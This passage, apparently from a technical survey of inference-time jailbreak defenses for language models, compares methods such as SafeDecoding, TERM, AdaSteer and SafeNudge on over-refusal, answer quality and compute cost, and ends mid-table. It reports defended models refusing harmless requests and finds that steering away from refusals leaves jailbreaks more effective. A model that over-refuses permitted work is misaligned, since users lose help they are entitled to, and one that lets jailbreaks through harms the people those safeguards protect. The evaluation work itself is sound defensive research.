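Qwen3.5-4B does not fit this pattern. It refused only 6 of the 250 harmless prompts without a defense, the fewest of these models, so it should have had the widest margins. A more likely cause is the loss of its reasoning under SafeDecoding. Reasoning through a question about killing a process gives a model the chance to notice that the process is a program. Without reasoning, the opening of the answer depends more on how the prompt sounds. One could test this explanation by running Qwen undefended with its reasoning switched off, and then by applying SafeDecoding to the first two tokens after the reasoning ends.

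Refusal rates also depend on the expert, which SafeDecoding builds separately for each model from that model's own refusals. Two experts built the same way can lose different amounts of margin on the same harmless question. A refusal rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with identical settings.

### Seven defenses on three models

To test TERM, their own defense, Dang and colleagues compared it with seven methods that Mia and colleagues left out. ROSE and Self-CD use contrastive decoding, and the other five steer activations. Two of those five are the conditional methods CAST and AdaSteer. The remaining three work as follows:

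- Jailbreak Antidote adds a safety direction that touches only some of the numbers in the hidden state.
- Surgical finds a direction associated with mistaken refusals, takes out the part it shares with justified refusals, and removes the rest from the hidden state.
- InferAligner borrows safety directions from a different model that already has safety training, and a gate controls when to apply them.

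Every method ran on the same prompts with the same decoding settings, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Each cell shows the share of harmless prompts refused, averaged over XSTest and OKTest, followed by the share of jailbreaks blocked, averaged over seven attacks.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% / 38.1% | 5.0% / 41.4% | 13.7% / 30.3% |
| ROSE | 9.5% / 79.9% | 3.0% / 45.0% | 18.3% / 50.9% |
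| Self-CD | 6.3% / 55.0% | 4.0% / 37.6% | 14.8% / 31.6% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 8.6% / 76.6% | 6.8% / 69.6% | 16.7% / 41.6% |
| Surgical | 17.6% / 75.7% | 4.8% / 40.0% | 9.4% / 79.0% |
| InferAligner | 19.5% / 71.9% | 6.6% / 65.9% | 25.6% / 70.7% |
| CAST | 5.0% / 63.4% | 4.4% / 42.0% | 18.1% / 34.1% |
| AdaSteer | 2.1% / 91.9% | 8.9% / 91.7% | 7.2% / 85.9% |
| TERM | 1.4% / 97.0% | 0.6% / 98.4% | 6.8% / 89.3% |

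Leaving TERM aside, seven defenses were each tested on three models. Refusals rose in 13 of the 21 combinations and fell in 8. Most of the changes were small, and a change of one or two points is only a handful of prompts. Refusals rose by more than five points only with Surgical on Llama and with InferAligner on Llama and Gemma. InferAligner and Jailbreak Antidote were the only methods that raised refusals on all three models. Self-CD, which was designed to reduce unnecessary refusals, changed them by a point or less in either direction.

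The table also shows no consistent relationship between refusing harmless prompts and blocking attacks. On Llama, InferAligner refused nine times as many harmless prompts as AdaSteer, yet the share of attacks it blocked was 20 points lower. CAST did well on Llama, but on Gemma it blocked hardly more attacks than the undefended model and still refused more harmless prompts.

### A general shift or better recognition of harm

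One way to explain these patterns is to ask whether a defense has made a model more reluctant in general or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call the first effect a safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination. To measure them, they asked the model in a separate prompt whether it should comply with or refuse a request, then compared the probability it gave to refusing with and without each defense. A safety shift raises the average probability for harmful and harmless requests alike, while harmfulness discrimination widens the gap between the two groups.

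Most of their tests used models that take images as well as text, mainly LLaVA-1.5. They grouped SafeDecoding with safety reminders in the prompt and safety fine-tuning, as methods that produce a general shift toward refusal. Methods that rewrite the request, for example by first extracting its intention, improved the model's recognition of harmful requests. The methods fell into the same groups when tested on Llama-3.1-8B with XSTest.

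SafeDecoding recognizes harm only as well as its expert model does, so its design suggests a general shift toward refusal. Later results fit that account less well. On Qwen3.5-4B, SafeDecoding did behave like a general shift, raising refusals of harmless prompts by 13 points. Compliance with XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts stayed about the same, at 4.2% against 3.7% without the defense, because Qwen already refused nearly all of them. A model with good safety training has little to gain on plain harmful requests, so a general shift will show up mainly as lost answers to harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, SafeDecoding halved the success of jailbreaks without raising refusals of harmless prompts, which a general shift should not do.

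Rewriting the request caused more refusals in Mia and colleagues' comparison than Long and colleagues' grouping would predict. With Intention Analysis, Qwen refused 23% of harmless prompts and Llama refused 32%. With Paraphrase, another rewriting method, they refused 19% and 33%. In Long and colleagues' tests, extracting the intention first raised the share of tricky harmless requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from 97% to 99%. That model may have been too permissive for over-refusal to appear, since without a defense it refused only 14% of the harmful requests in the same set.

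Dang and colleagues' results suggest that whether a defense recognizes harm depends on the model as well as the defense. AdaSteer blocked far more attacks on all three models. It reduced harmless refusals on Llama and Gemma, as expected of a method that recognizes harm, but raised them from 5.0% to 8.9% on Qwen2.5, mostly because refusals on OKTest more than doubled.

The distinction also rests on an indirect measurement, a yes-or-no question that asks the model to judge a request. When Long and colleagues ranked the defenses by how many harmful requests they stopped, the rankings from this question and from actual answers had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models tended to refuse more often when asked to judge a request than when asked to answer it. Long and colleagues say they have not validated the question as a measure of a model's tendency to refuse. For someone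 choosing a defense, a more direct test is to count refused harmless prompts and successful jailbreaks on the model that will run it.

### Acting only when a risk signal fires

A defense can reduce over-refusal by leaving most requests alone. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) checks each prompt before generation starts and intervenes only if the prompt fails. The check computes two gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make the replies "Sure" and "Sorry", respectively, more likely. It then compares both with reference gradients from a few harmful example prompts. If both are similar enough, the method writes the first words of a refusal into the answer and lets the model continue from there. Otherwise the model decodes normally.

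An earlier detector, GradSafe, relied on "Sure" alone. On XSTest, adding the second comparison cut false alarms from 32 to 15 of the 250 harmless prompts, but raised the number of missed harmful prompts from 10 to 18 out of 200. These counts are calculated from the precision and recall that Chiniya and colleagues report. Their false-positive percentages are lower because they divide by all 450 prompts, including the harmful ones. Dividing by the harmless prompts alone raises the rate for the 15 false alarms from 3.3% to 6.0%, and the rate for SafeDecoding from 45.1% to 81.2%.

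Even 6.0% probably understates the refusals a user would see. It matches the paper's separate figure for Llama 2 7B, which refused 50 of the same harmless prompts without any defense when Wang and colleagues tested it. A prompt that passes the check still goes to the model, which can refuse it, so the check limits only the refusals that the defense adds. The check itself raised more false alarms on newer models, flagging 24 of 250 prompts (9.6%) with Llama-3.2-3B and 29 (11.6%) with Qwen3-8B.

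A false alarm is also hard to recover from, because the response already contains the refusal. The method refused harmless prompts such as "How do I whittle a knife?" and a question about how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues propose adding harmless examples from such areas to the small set that calibrates the detector. An experiment they cite gives little reason to expect much improvement, since GradSafe's accuracy on XSTest barely changed when the number of harmless examples rose from two to ten. However, those examples did not come from the problem areas, so the experiment does not settle whether the proposal would work.

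### Comparing each prompt with itself

TERM uses a signal that varies with the prompt. At one layer of the network, it measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the recent text. Zero means that all the attention goes to one token, and one means that it is spread equally. TERM takes this reading at the end of the prompt, as a baseline, and again at each step of the answer. It then does the following:

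1. It subtracts the baseline and a small safety margin from the current reading.
2. It divides the result by the typical size of recent gaps, so that the same threshold works for models whose readings differ in scale.
3. It passes the result through a steep threshold that gives a number between 0 and 1, and averages that number with the value from the previous step. The outcome is a control signal, C.
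4. It multiplies the layer's update to the most recent tokens by 1 − 9C, but never by less than −1.

A multiplier of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the layer's update and −1 reverses it. With the settings Dang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, the reversal is complete once C reaches about 0.22. One strong reading raises C from zero to about 0.5, which is enough to reverse the update fully. The averaging mainly keeps the reversal going for a token or two after the reading falls.

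The baseline keeps the defense from refusing most harmless prompts. When Dang and colleagues removed it on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.43% to 77.83%, although the defense still blocked 93.7% of attacks. Removing the averaging over time raised refusals to 83.4%. The other two parts, the rescaling in step 2 and the option to reverse the update, are needed to block attacks. When either was removed, refusals stayed below 5%, but the defense blocked only about 41% of attacks, hardly more than the undefended model.

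The baseline seems to matter so much because an attention reading can't be negative. If only a small margin is subtracted from it, the result is positive for almost every prompt, and the intervention is on almost all the time. Reversing a layer's update evidently stops the model from answering harmful and harmless requests alike, and the comparison with the prompt determines when to reverse it.

Some of those refusals may be garbled text, because Dang and colleagues count any answer without substance as an over-refusal. Garbled text also counts as blocking an attack. When they moved the intervention to the last layer of the network, the defense blocked 96% to 100% of attacks and failed to answer 96% to 99% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A broken model would get similar scores. Widening the intervention had a similar but milder effect. Refusals rose from 1.2% when TERM changed the last 8 tokens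 to 15.6% when it changed the last 128, without blocking more attacks.

The reported refusal rate of 1.2%, or three prompts, is probably somewhat too low. Dang and colleagues measured refusals on XSTest while varying the strength, threshold, window size and layers, and their chosen settings had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in every sweep. Other reasonable values for the strength and threshold gave rates of up to 6%, or 15 prompts. If the researchers used those sweeps to pick the settings, then XSTest was both the tuning set and the test set.

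TERM raised refusals on some models, from 2.9% to 7.4% on Qwen3-14B and from 8.7% to 11.7% on Gemma-3-4B. For Qwen3-14B, Dang and colleagues reported changes in both directions, which few papers do. Of 550 harmless prompts, 9 went from refused to answered and 33 from answered to refused. A split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Among attacks, 15.9% went from succeeding to failing and 8.6% from failing to succeeding. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, TERM changed very little because the undefended model already blocked 94.6% of the attacks.

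### Steering away from mistaken refusals

A third remedy corrects the model's own refusals of harmless requests as well as those that a defense would add. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, first run the model on harmless and harmful prompts and save its hidden state at every token. States count as good if the model answered a harmless request or refused a harmful one, and as bad otherwise. A small separate network learns to give bad states a high score, called energy, and good states a low one. At each token during generation, the method calculates a small change to the hidden state that would lower its energy, then applies it. A state that already has low energy should hardly change.

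On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model answered rose from 57.3% to 82.6%, and the share of XSTest prompts from 85.2% to 97.6%. Compliance with two sets of harmful requests stayed near 10%. Other methods in the comparison reduced safety more for a similar gain. With AdaSteer, the model answered 81.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but compliance with harmful requests rose by about three percentage points on both sets. A safety-focused system prompt lowered compliance with harmful requests to 3.0% and 2.3%, but the model answered only 37.6% of XSTest prompts.

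The labels are the weak point. Jiang and colleagues classify a response as a refusal by searching it for phrases such as "I'm sorry", then give every token in the response the same label. If an answer opens with an apology but goes on to help, all of it is labeled bad, and the network learns to avoid the helpful part too. The network also learns from the requests in its training set, so its response to an unfamiliar jailbreak would need to be tested separately.

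That question is serious for any method that steers away from refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models to reduce over-refusal. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they either included refusals of such requests in the examples used to fit the steering or used a method with a similar safeguard built in. They then tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests, both unaltered and combined with each of 25 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers.

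After steering, the models mostly stayed safe on plain harmful requests but became less safe on jailbreaks. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 97% of the plain requests and 55% of the jailbreaks. Steering changed its safety on plain requests by between +1 and −10 points, depending on the method, and lowered its safety on jailbreaks by 19 to 30 points. Jailbreak safety also fell by 5 to 18 points for the other three models. The methods that answered the most harmless requests tended to reduce safety the most.

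Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in the hidden states. A harmful request behind a jailbreak prompt produced states close to those of ordinary harmless requests. Steering the model toward answering whatever looks harmless will therefore also help the jailbreak. The safety expert has the opposite problem, because pushing the model toward refusal also makes it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

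One of their five methods removes the same kind of direction as Surgical, and the results for it conflict. Goyal and Daumé found that on Llama-3.1-8B it eliminated refusals on their sample of OR-Bench-Hard and cut jailbreak safety from 55% to 30%. Jiang and colleagues also found fewer refusals with Surgical on that model. Dang and colleagues, however, found that refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 17.6% and blocked attacks doubled. The three groups used different prompts and judges, but that would not normally explain why refusals fell in two studies and tripled in the third. Differences in implementation are a more likely cause, and anyone planning to use the method should measure its effects on refusals and safety again.

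Some methods, including AdaSteer, also fit the steering on jailbreak prompts, which might close the gap. Goyal and Daumé doubt that this will carry over to new kinds of attack. In Dang and colleagues' tests, AdaSteer blocked at least 86% of jailbreaks on all three models, but on Qwen2.5 it raised refusals of OKTest's harmless questions from 6% to 13%.

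## How to detect losses in writing quality and task accuracy

A refusal rate measures only how often the model declines to answer. A defended model can answer every harmless request and still write vaguer text, ignore part of the instructions or make arithmetic errors. Testers measure these losses by running ordinary tasks with and without the defense and scoring both sets of answers. Each test detects only some kinds of damage, so a defense that looks harmless on one test can show a loss on another.

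### How two tokens can change a whole answer

A defense that changes only the opening of an answer still affects the rest, because the model continues from words it would not otherwise have generated. These invented examples show possible effects.

| Request | Usual opening | Steered opening | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product list in JSON, a data format that programs read | { | I | A sentence comes before the data, and the program rejects the answer |
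| A math word problem | Let's | The | The model states a result without working it out |
| Whether a mole needs a doctor's attention | Most | I'm | The answer opens with a disclaimer and stays cautious |
| A hard question to a reasoning model | The marker that starts its reasoning | Sure | The model answers without reasoning |

Accuracy drops most in the math example, because a model does part of its calculation by writing out steps, each of which becomes input for the next. A model that opens with "The answer is" has to produce the number almost immediately, before it can write out those steps.

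SafeDecoding can change an opening in this way without causing a refusal, because the main model's most likely opening drops out of the shared set if the safety expert ranks it low. Xu and colleagues warn that a small shared set of tokens can make answers less varied and less helpful. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) adds that SafeDecoding does not preserve the model's usual distribution of answers under high-temperature sampling, even for answers that are not refusals.

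### Why steering every token can do more damage

Suppose steering changes the chosen token 1% of the time, independently at each step. In answers of 300 tokens, a defense that acts on only two tokens alters about 2% of answers, while one that acts on every token alters about 95%. Many of those changes swap one good word for another, but in a calculation or a program a single wrong token can make the result wrong.

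The safety expert may also be bad at the task. Suppose the next digit should be 7, and the main model gives 7 a probability of 0.50 and 8 a probability of 0.35. A small expert that is weak at arithmetic gives them 0.05 and 0.60. With a mixing strength of only 0.3, the mixture gives 7 a score of 0.365 and 8 a score of 0.425, so the mixture picks the wrong digit.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a safety-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters to steer Llama 2 13B throughout its answers. A high mixing strength severely lowered the larger model's math score, and a low one did not protect it from harmful openings, so they designed SSD to change its mixing rule during the answer.

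Activation steering can also fail by making the text incoherent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an attempt to strengthen refusal in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model with little safety training. Weak steering left the output unchanged, and strong steering made it degenerate before the model refused anything. The paper attributes this to the model having learned little refusal behavior to amplify. The model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, so accurate harm detection does not guarantee that steering will work.

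### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token of the finished answer, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if the model had been choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text usually scores low and garbled text scores high. The measure needs no judge and no correct answer, so it takes little effort to compute.

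In *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) used it to test SafeNudge, a defense in which a small classifier reads the model's hidden state as the model generates its answer. When the classifier detects harmful content, the software inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, in which the model apologizes and promises a safe answer. The software then repeats the last few visible tokens so the user sees continuous text. SafeNudge does this at most once per answer.

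The researchers compared it with c-FUDGE, their version of an older method that checks the candidates for every token and removes those a classifier labels unsafe. They used 260 harmful requests, forcing each answer to begin as if the model had agreed, and 260 ordinary tasks from IFEval, a test of following instructions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it without safety training.

| Model and defense | Perplexity, harmful requests | Perplexity, IFEval | Seconds per token, IFEval | IFEval score |
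|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 5.4 | 10.5 | 0.261 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeNudge | 6.6 | 14.5 | 0.313 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, c-FUDGE | 20.2 | 11.1 | 0.740 | 56% |
| Uncensored version, no defense | 3.6 | 15.2 | 0.259 | 60% |
| Uncensored version, SafeNudge | 3.8 | 15.4 | 0.306 | 56% |
| Uncensored version, c-FUDGE | 13.4 | 14.2 | 0.737 | 54% |

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, SafeNudge cut the share of unsafe answers from 55% to 25% and raised the time per token from 0.223 to 0.295 seconds. c-FUDGE, which filters every token, took 0.685 seconds per token and nearly quadrupled perplexity, which suggests that the filtering made the text much less natural.

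Perplexity did not track how well the models followed instructions. On the uncensored model, c-FUDGE lowered perplexity on IFEval but also lowered the IFEval score by 6 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeNudge raised perplexity on the same tasks far more than c-FUDGE did, but the two defenses' scores differed by only a point. A fluent answer can ignore the question, and stock refusals and repetitive text can have very low perplexity because they are highly predictable.

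In Fonseca and colleagues' results, the IFEval score is 6 points lower with SafeNudge, a loss of roughly a tenth of the tasks that the undefended model got right, though they describe the loss as about 5%. The size of the loss is uncertain because 6 points is only about 16 of 260 tasks. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval from a fall of 14.5 points to a rise of 2.5, and the paper does not report how many tasks changed in each direction.

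The 250-token limit on answers could also have affected the result. The researchers say it partly explains why the undefended model's score differed from its official one. They also trained the classifier on other IFEval tasks as examples of harmless requests, so it probably raises fewer false alarms on IFEval than on unfamiliar requests.

### Scores from a judge

MT-Bench and Just-Eval use an LLM judge to rate answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and its answers are scored from 1 to 10. Just-Eval answers are scored from 1 to 5 on five qualities. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on both, using 800 instructions from Just-Eval.

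| | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Helpfulness | 4.25 | 4.07 | 4.15 | 3.93 |
| Depth | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.97 | 3.83 |
| Clarity | 4.78 | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.82 |
| Factuality | 4.34 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.34 |
| Engagement | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.79 | 4.66 |

MT-Bench scores fell by 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2, which Xu and colleagues call negligible. In the separate Just-Eval ratings, Vicuna's average across all five ratings fell by only 1%, but helpfulness and depth fell by 4% to 5% while the other three rose slightly. The answers may have become clearer but less thorough.

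Judged tests such as MT-Bench are good at detecting large failures. Llama 2 scored 1.31 on MT-Bench, close to the minimum, when it used Self-Examination, a defense in which the model checks its own output for harm. Xu and colleagues think the defense mistook many harmless answers for harmful ones and replaced them with refusals.

Small or concentrated losses are harder to detect. Only ten of MT-Bench's 80 questions are math, so if a model's math score fell from 3 to 2, its overall score would fall by just 0.125. The overall score is the average of 160 ratings, two for each question. SafeDecoding's fall of 0.07 on Vicuna is about 11 rating points in total, which two bad answers could account for.

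A judge can also compare two answers to the same request directly, which is more sensitive than rating each one alone. Dang and colleagues used this method and found that ROSE and Self-CD answers lost almost every time.

### Judged scores beside checkable ones

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, each with a single numerical answer that a program can check. Wang and colleagues ran both GSM8K and Just-Eval on the same 2023 models. The averages below are calculated from their five Just-Eval ratings. Deep-Align is a retrained version of the model, not a decoding-time defense, but it helps show what the judge misses.

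| Model and defense | Helpfulness | Average of five ratings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, no defense | 4.12 | 4.13 | 24.6% |
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 3.95 | 4.08 | 15.5% |
| Vicuna, SSD | 3.98 | 4.06 | 22.4% |
| Vicuna, Deep-Align | 3.95 | 4.24 | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, no defense | 4.15 | 4.41 | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, SafeDecoding | 3.87 | 4.26 | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, SSD | 4.08 | 4.36 | 13.7% |
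| Llama 2 7B, Deep-Align | 4.00 | 4.31 | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, no defense | 4.40 | 4.56 | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, SafeDecoding | 4.16 | 4.44 | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, SSD | 4.36 | 4.55 | 26.5% |

SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's helpfulness by 4% and its math score by more than a third. Retraining the model with Deep-Align more than halved its math score but raised its average Just-Eval rating, mainly because the judge found the answers more engaging. A tester who used only Just-Eval would have concluded that the retraining had improved the model.

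On Llama 2 13B, which defense did more harm depended on the test. SSD barely changed helpfulness but lowered the math score by 5.8 points, almost a fifth of the original. SafeDecoding reduced helpfulness more but hardly affected the math score. These results fit how the defenses work. SafeDecoding changes only the opening of an answer, which sets the tone, and the main model then writes the rest on its own. SSD uses a small model throughout the answer, and Wang and colleagues say that this model is very inaccurate on GSM8K.

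Vicuna shows the reverse, losing far more math accuracy under SafeDecoding than under SSD, even though SafeDecoding steers only two tokens. The strength of the steering may matter as much as its length, since SafeDecoding's standard mixing strength is 3, while SSD starts at 0.45 on Vicuna. The steered opening may also have led Vicuna to skip the working in its answers, but nobody has shown this. Reading a few dozen failed answers would be a good way to check.

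The scoring method makes all these math results less certain. Wang and colleagues say they measured accuracy on GSM8K with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference text. The usual method is to extract the final number and check whether it is right. ROUGE-1 can score a wrong solution above a correct one if its wording is closer to the reference. SafeDecoding could therefore lower Vicuna's score by shortening its solutions, even if it caused no more wrong answers.

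The scores are low for a comparison of whole solutions, which normally share many numbers and common words. Wang and colleagues may therefore have applied ROUGE-1 only to the final answer, where it would work much like an ordinary accuracy check. This is unclear from the paper, so these figures cannot safely be compared with GSM8K accuracies from other papers.

If the researchers used all 1,319 test problems and the scores are accuracies, sampling error could easily produce a difference of less than about three points. SafeDecoding's losses on both Llama models and SSD's losses on Vicuna and Llama 2 7B are that small. SafeDecoding's 9.1-point loss on Vicuna and SSD's 5.8-point loss on Llama 2 13B are too large to be easily explained by chance.

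### Following instructions exactly

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more such instructions. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answer follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions followed. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, while loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after its first line, last line or formatting marks are removed.

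Li and colleagues ran IFEval on Llama 2 7B with SafeDecoding and with DETAM, their own defense.

| Llama 2 7B with | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, strict | Instructions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 29.4% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 51.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 22.2% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 44.0% |
| DETAM | 26.6% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 44.8% |

SafeDecoding lowered the number of prompts answered correctly under the strict score from 159 to 120, a loss of about a quarter. Xu and colleagues had found a 5% loss on MT-Bench for the same model.

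The damage went beyond an added opening apology, which could break an instruction about format or length. The loose score ignores the first line, yet it fell by 8.3 points, slightly more than the strict score. Some of the failed answers may have been refusals, which count as failures on IFEval.

IFEval checks an answer's form, not its truth, so a 400-word answer can pass even if it is nonsense. But it can expose broken text that safety tests misclassify. Li and colleagues found that changing too many of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model uses, produced incoherent output. Their test, which looked for refusal phrases, counted this output as successful attacks. Dang and colleagues' tests instead counted text without substance as blocked attacks. Running an ordinary task at the same settings shows whether the model can still write.

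### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these results come from models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first works through the problem in a long private text, and a defense can interfere with that too. When Mia and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Qwen3.5-4B, the reasoning nearly vanished and the quality score fell by 19 points.

As suggested earlier, the two steered tokens may have kept Qwen from starting to reason. This is still an inference, but it fits two other results. SafeDecoding did little harm to Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason first. With SafeDecoding, Qwen took about as long to choose tools as before, but its time to write the final response fell from 63 to 23 seconds. Refusals explain little of the drop, because Qwen still answered 84% of the harmless prompts.

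The three ratings behind the quality score did not fall together.

| Qwen3.5-4B with | Relevance | Response quality | Helpfulness | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.5% | 67.3% | 66.5% | 1,020 |
| SafeDecoding | 92.8% | 40.5% | 38.3% | 11 |
| Paraphrase | 87.5% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 680 |
| Self-Reminder | 95.6% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 1,059 |

With SafeDecoding, Qwen's answers stayed on topic but became much less complete and useful, so a test of relevance alone would have detected little of the problem. The answers were probably also shorter, since the number of non-reasoning tokens fell from about 1,265 to 599.

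Lost reasoning is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure quality. Paraphrase, which rewords the user's request, kept two thirds of the reasoning but still had the lowest ratings of the four, perhaps because the rewording lost part of the question. Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, kept all the reasoning and improved the ratings.

These ratings come from XSTest's short safety questions, so they do not measure performance on problems that need long reasoning. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) tested reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. SafeInfer, which steers the model while it generates, lowered accuracy by 36.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.2 points on GPQA. The paper attributes the loss to SafeInfer's direct changes to the model's internal states.

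GPQA may understate how much a defense harms accuracy, because its questions have four options and a model that has lost its ability to reason can still get about a quarter right by guessing. Guessing rarely works on MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

The paper's own method, SafeRemind, adds short safety reminders to the model's reasoning without changing its weights or internal states. It lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on MATH-500, a net loss of 11 problems, and by 2.5 points on GPQA. Its main drawback was not visible in the math scores but appeared in the over-refusal test, where the model tended to avoid factual questions such as what kind of drug crack is.

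How a defense responds to detected harm also affects reasoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSpec* that ending an answer as soon as one step looks unsafe can discard partly correct work, because safety scores for single steps are noisy. Their system goes back one step, adds a prompt to reconsider the request, and samples several alternatives, so a false alarm discards one step instead of the whole solution. But the added prompt and new samples can still change the result, so the method needs the same accuracy tests.

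### Which tests to run

A tester should use the same model settings and defense strength for these tests as for the jailbreak tests. Otherwise a paper can report a defense's safety at one strength and its effect on quality at another. The following tests would be a reasonable set for most services.

- **A blind comparison of answers to ordinary requests.** An LLM judge sees both answers without knowing which model had the defense, and the tester swaps their order to cancel any preference for the first. This catches vague or overcautious answers. Ratings of helpfulness and depth should be reported separately, because gains in style can hide losses there.
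- **A test with checkable answers at the right difficulty.** This catches wrong results that a judge overlooks. The undefended model should get perhaps 30% to 80% right, because a test it nearly always passes or fails leaves little room to see a change. GSM8K suits small or old models, and MATH-500 is better for stronger ones. A program should check the final answer instead of counting shared words.
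- **IFEval, with strict and loose scores.** It catches damage to format and length that matters when another program reads the output. A fall in the strict score alone suggests an added opening line, while a fall in both suggests something worse.
- **Coding tasks that run the code, if the service writes code.** One wrong token can break a program that looks correct to a judge, and MT-Bench has only ten coding questions.
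- **Some long answers with no tight length limit.** A defense that steers every token has more chances to do damage as the answer grows, and a limit such as 250 tokens hides this.
- **A record of reasoning tokens and answer length for every prompt.** This costs almost nothing and would have flagged the problem with Qwen immediately.
- **Perplexity, as an alarm for broken text.** It can quickly rule out settings that produce gibberish. The same separate model should score both runs, since a model tends to find its own usual wording more predictable.

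A tester with time for only two of these methods should choose the blind comparison and the test with checkable answers, because their errors differ most. As with refusals, the tester should also report how many of the test's answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

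## Counting the extra computation

A reader can estimate most of a defense's extra computation without running it, by counting the forward passes its description calls for. The count will not match the measured running time, but it shows which steps add computation and whether a claim of low overhead is plausible.

Without a defense, a model that answers a 1,000-token prompt with 400 tokens needs one prefill pass and 399 further passes, or 400 in all. Prefill handles 1,000 tokens at once and each later pass handles one, so the model processes 1,000 + 399 = 1,399 tokens. The token count roughly tracks the amount of arithmetic, and so the hardware the operator pays for. The time a user waits depends more on how many passes must run one after another, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles a few tokens in one pass almost as fast as a single token.

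### The count for each family

SafeDecoding mixes in its safety expert for only the first two tokens of the answer. The expert has to process the prompt separately, because its internal results differ from the main model's, and then run once more for the second token. Passes rise only from 400 to 402, but tokens processed rise from 1,399 to 2,400, or 72%. This extra work is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the percentage increase is smaller for longer answers. It nearly doubles the tokens processed for a 20-token refusal and adds 20% for a 4,000-token answer.

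Contrastive methods such as ROSE and Self-CD run the model under two prompts for every token. The two runs can share very little computation, because the prompts usually differ near the beginning and what a model computes for each token depends on the text before it. The total is 800 passes and about 2,800 tokens, twice the undefended figures. The two runs can happen in parallel, so the number of sequential passes stays at 400.

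Scoring candidate tokens takes more computation. Suppose a defense appends each of the ten likeliest next tokens to the text and runs the full network on each result to score it. That takes ten passes for each of the 400 tokens. The pass on the winning candidate also gives the probabilities for the next token, so the method needs no separate main pass. The total is 4,001 passes, including the initial one over the prompt, and 5,000 tokens processed. If a separate model did the scoring, its 4,000 passes would be in addition to the usual 400.

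The extra computation is harder to count for a search that goes back and tries again, as in *RAIN*, because the number of retries depends on the request. Going back takes little computation, since the stored results for the text before the abandoned part are still valid. The extra computation comes mainly from generating the abandoned tokens and judging each attempt. For example, a hypothetical search that tries three versions of each ten-token piece would generate 1,200 tokens and make 120 judgments to produce a 400-token answer. If each judgment read the prompt and the answer so far from scratch, about 1,200 tokens on average, the judging alone would process 144,000 tokens, about a hundred times the undefended total. Reusing stored results can remove most of that, so a description of such a method should state how it does the judging.

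Activation steering adds almost no computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. Adding a steering direction to one layer takes 4,096 additions per token.

Monitoring hidden states also adds little computation until an alarm goes off. TrajGuard compares hidden states from eight layers with reference regions for harmless and harmful text. After an alarm, its judge reads the prompt and the answer so far. An alarm at token 100 therefore adds at least 1,100 tokens, more than SafeDecoding's expert processes for the whole answer. If the judge finds the text safe, TrajGuard resets the risk score so that the same evidence does not immediately trigger another check. Liu and colleagues report an overhead of 5.2 milliseconds per token, but multiplying that by 400 tokens could mislead, because the judge runs only after an alarm.

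The table also includes a defense that writes four answers in parallel after a single prefill and keeps the safest.

| Defense | Passes | Passes in sequence, if the others run side by side | Tokens processed |
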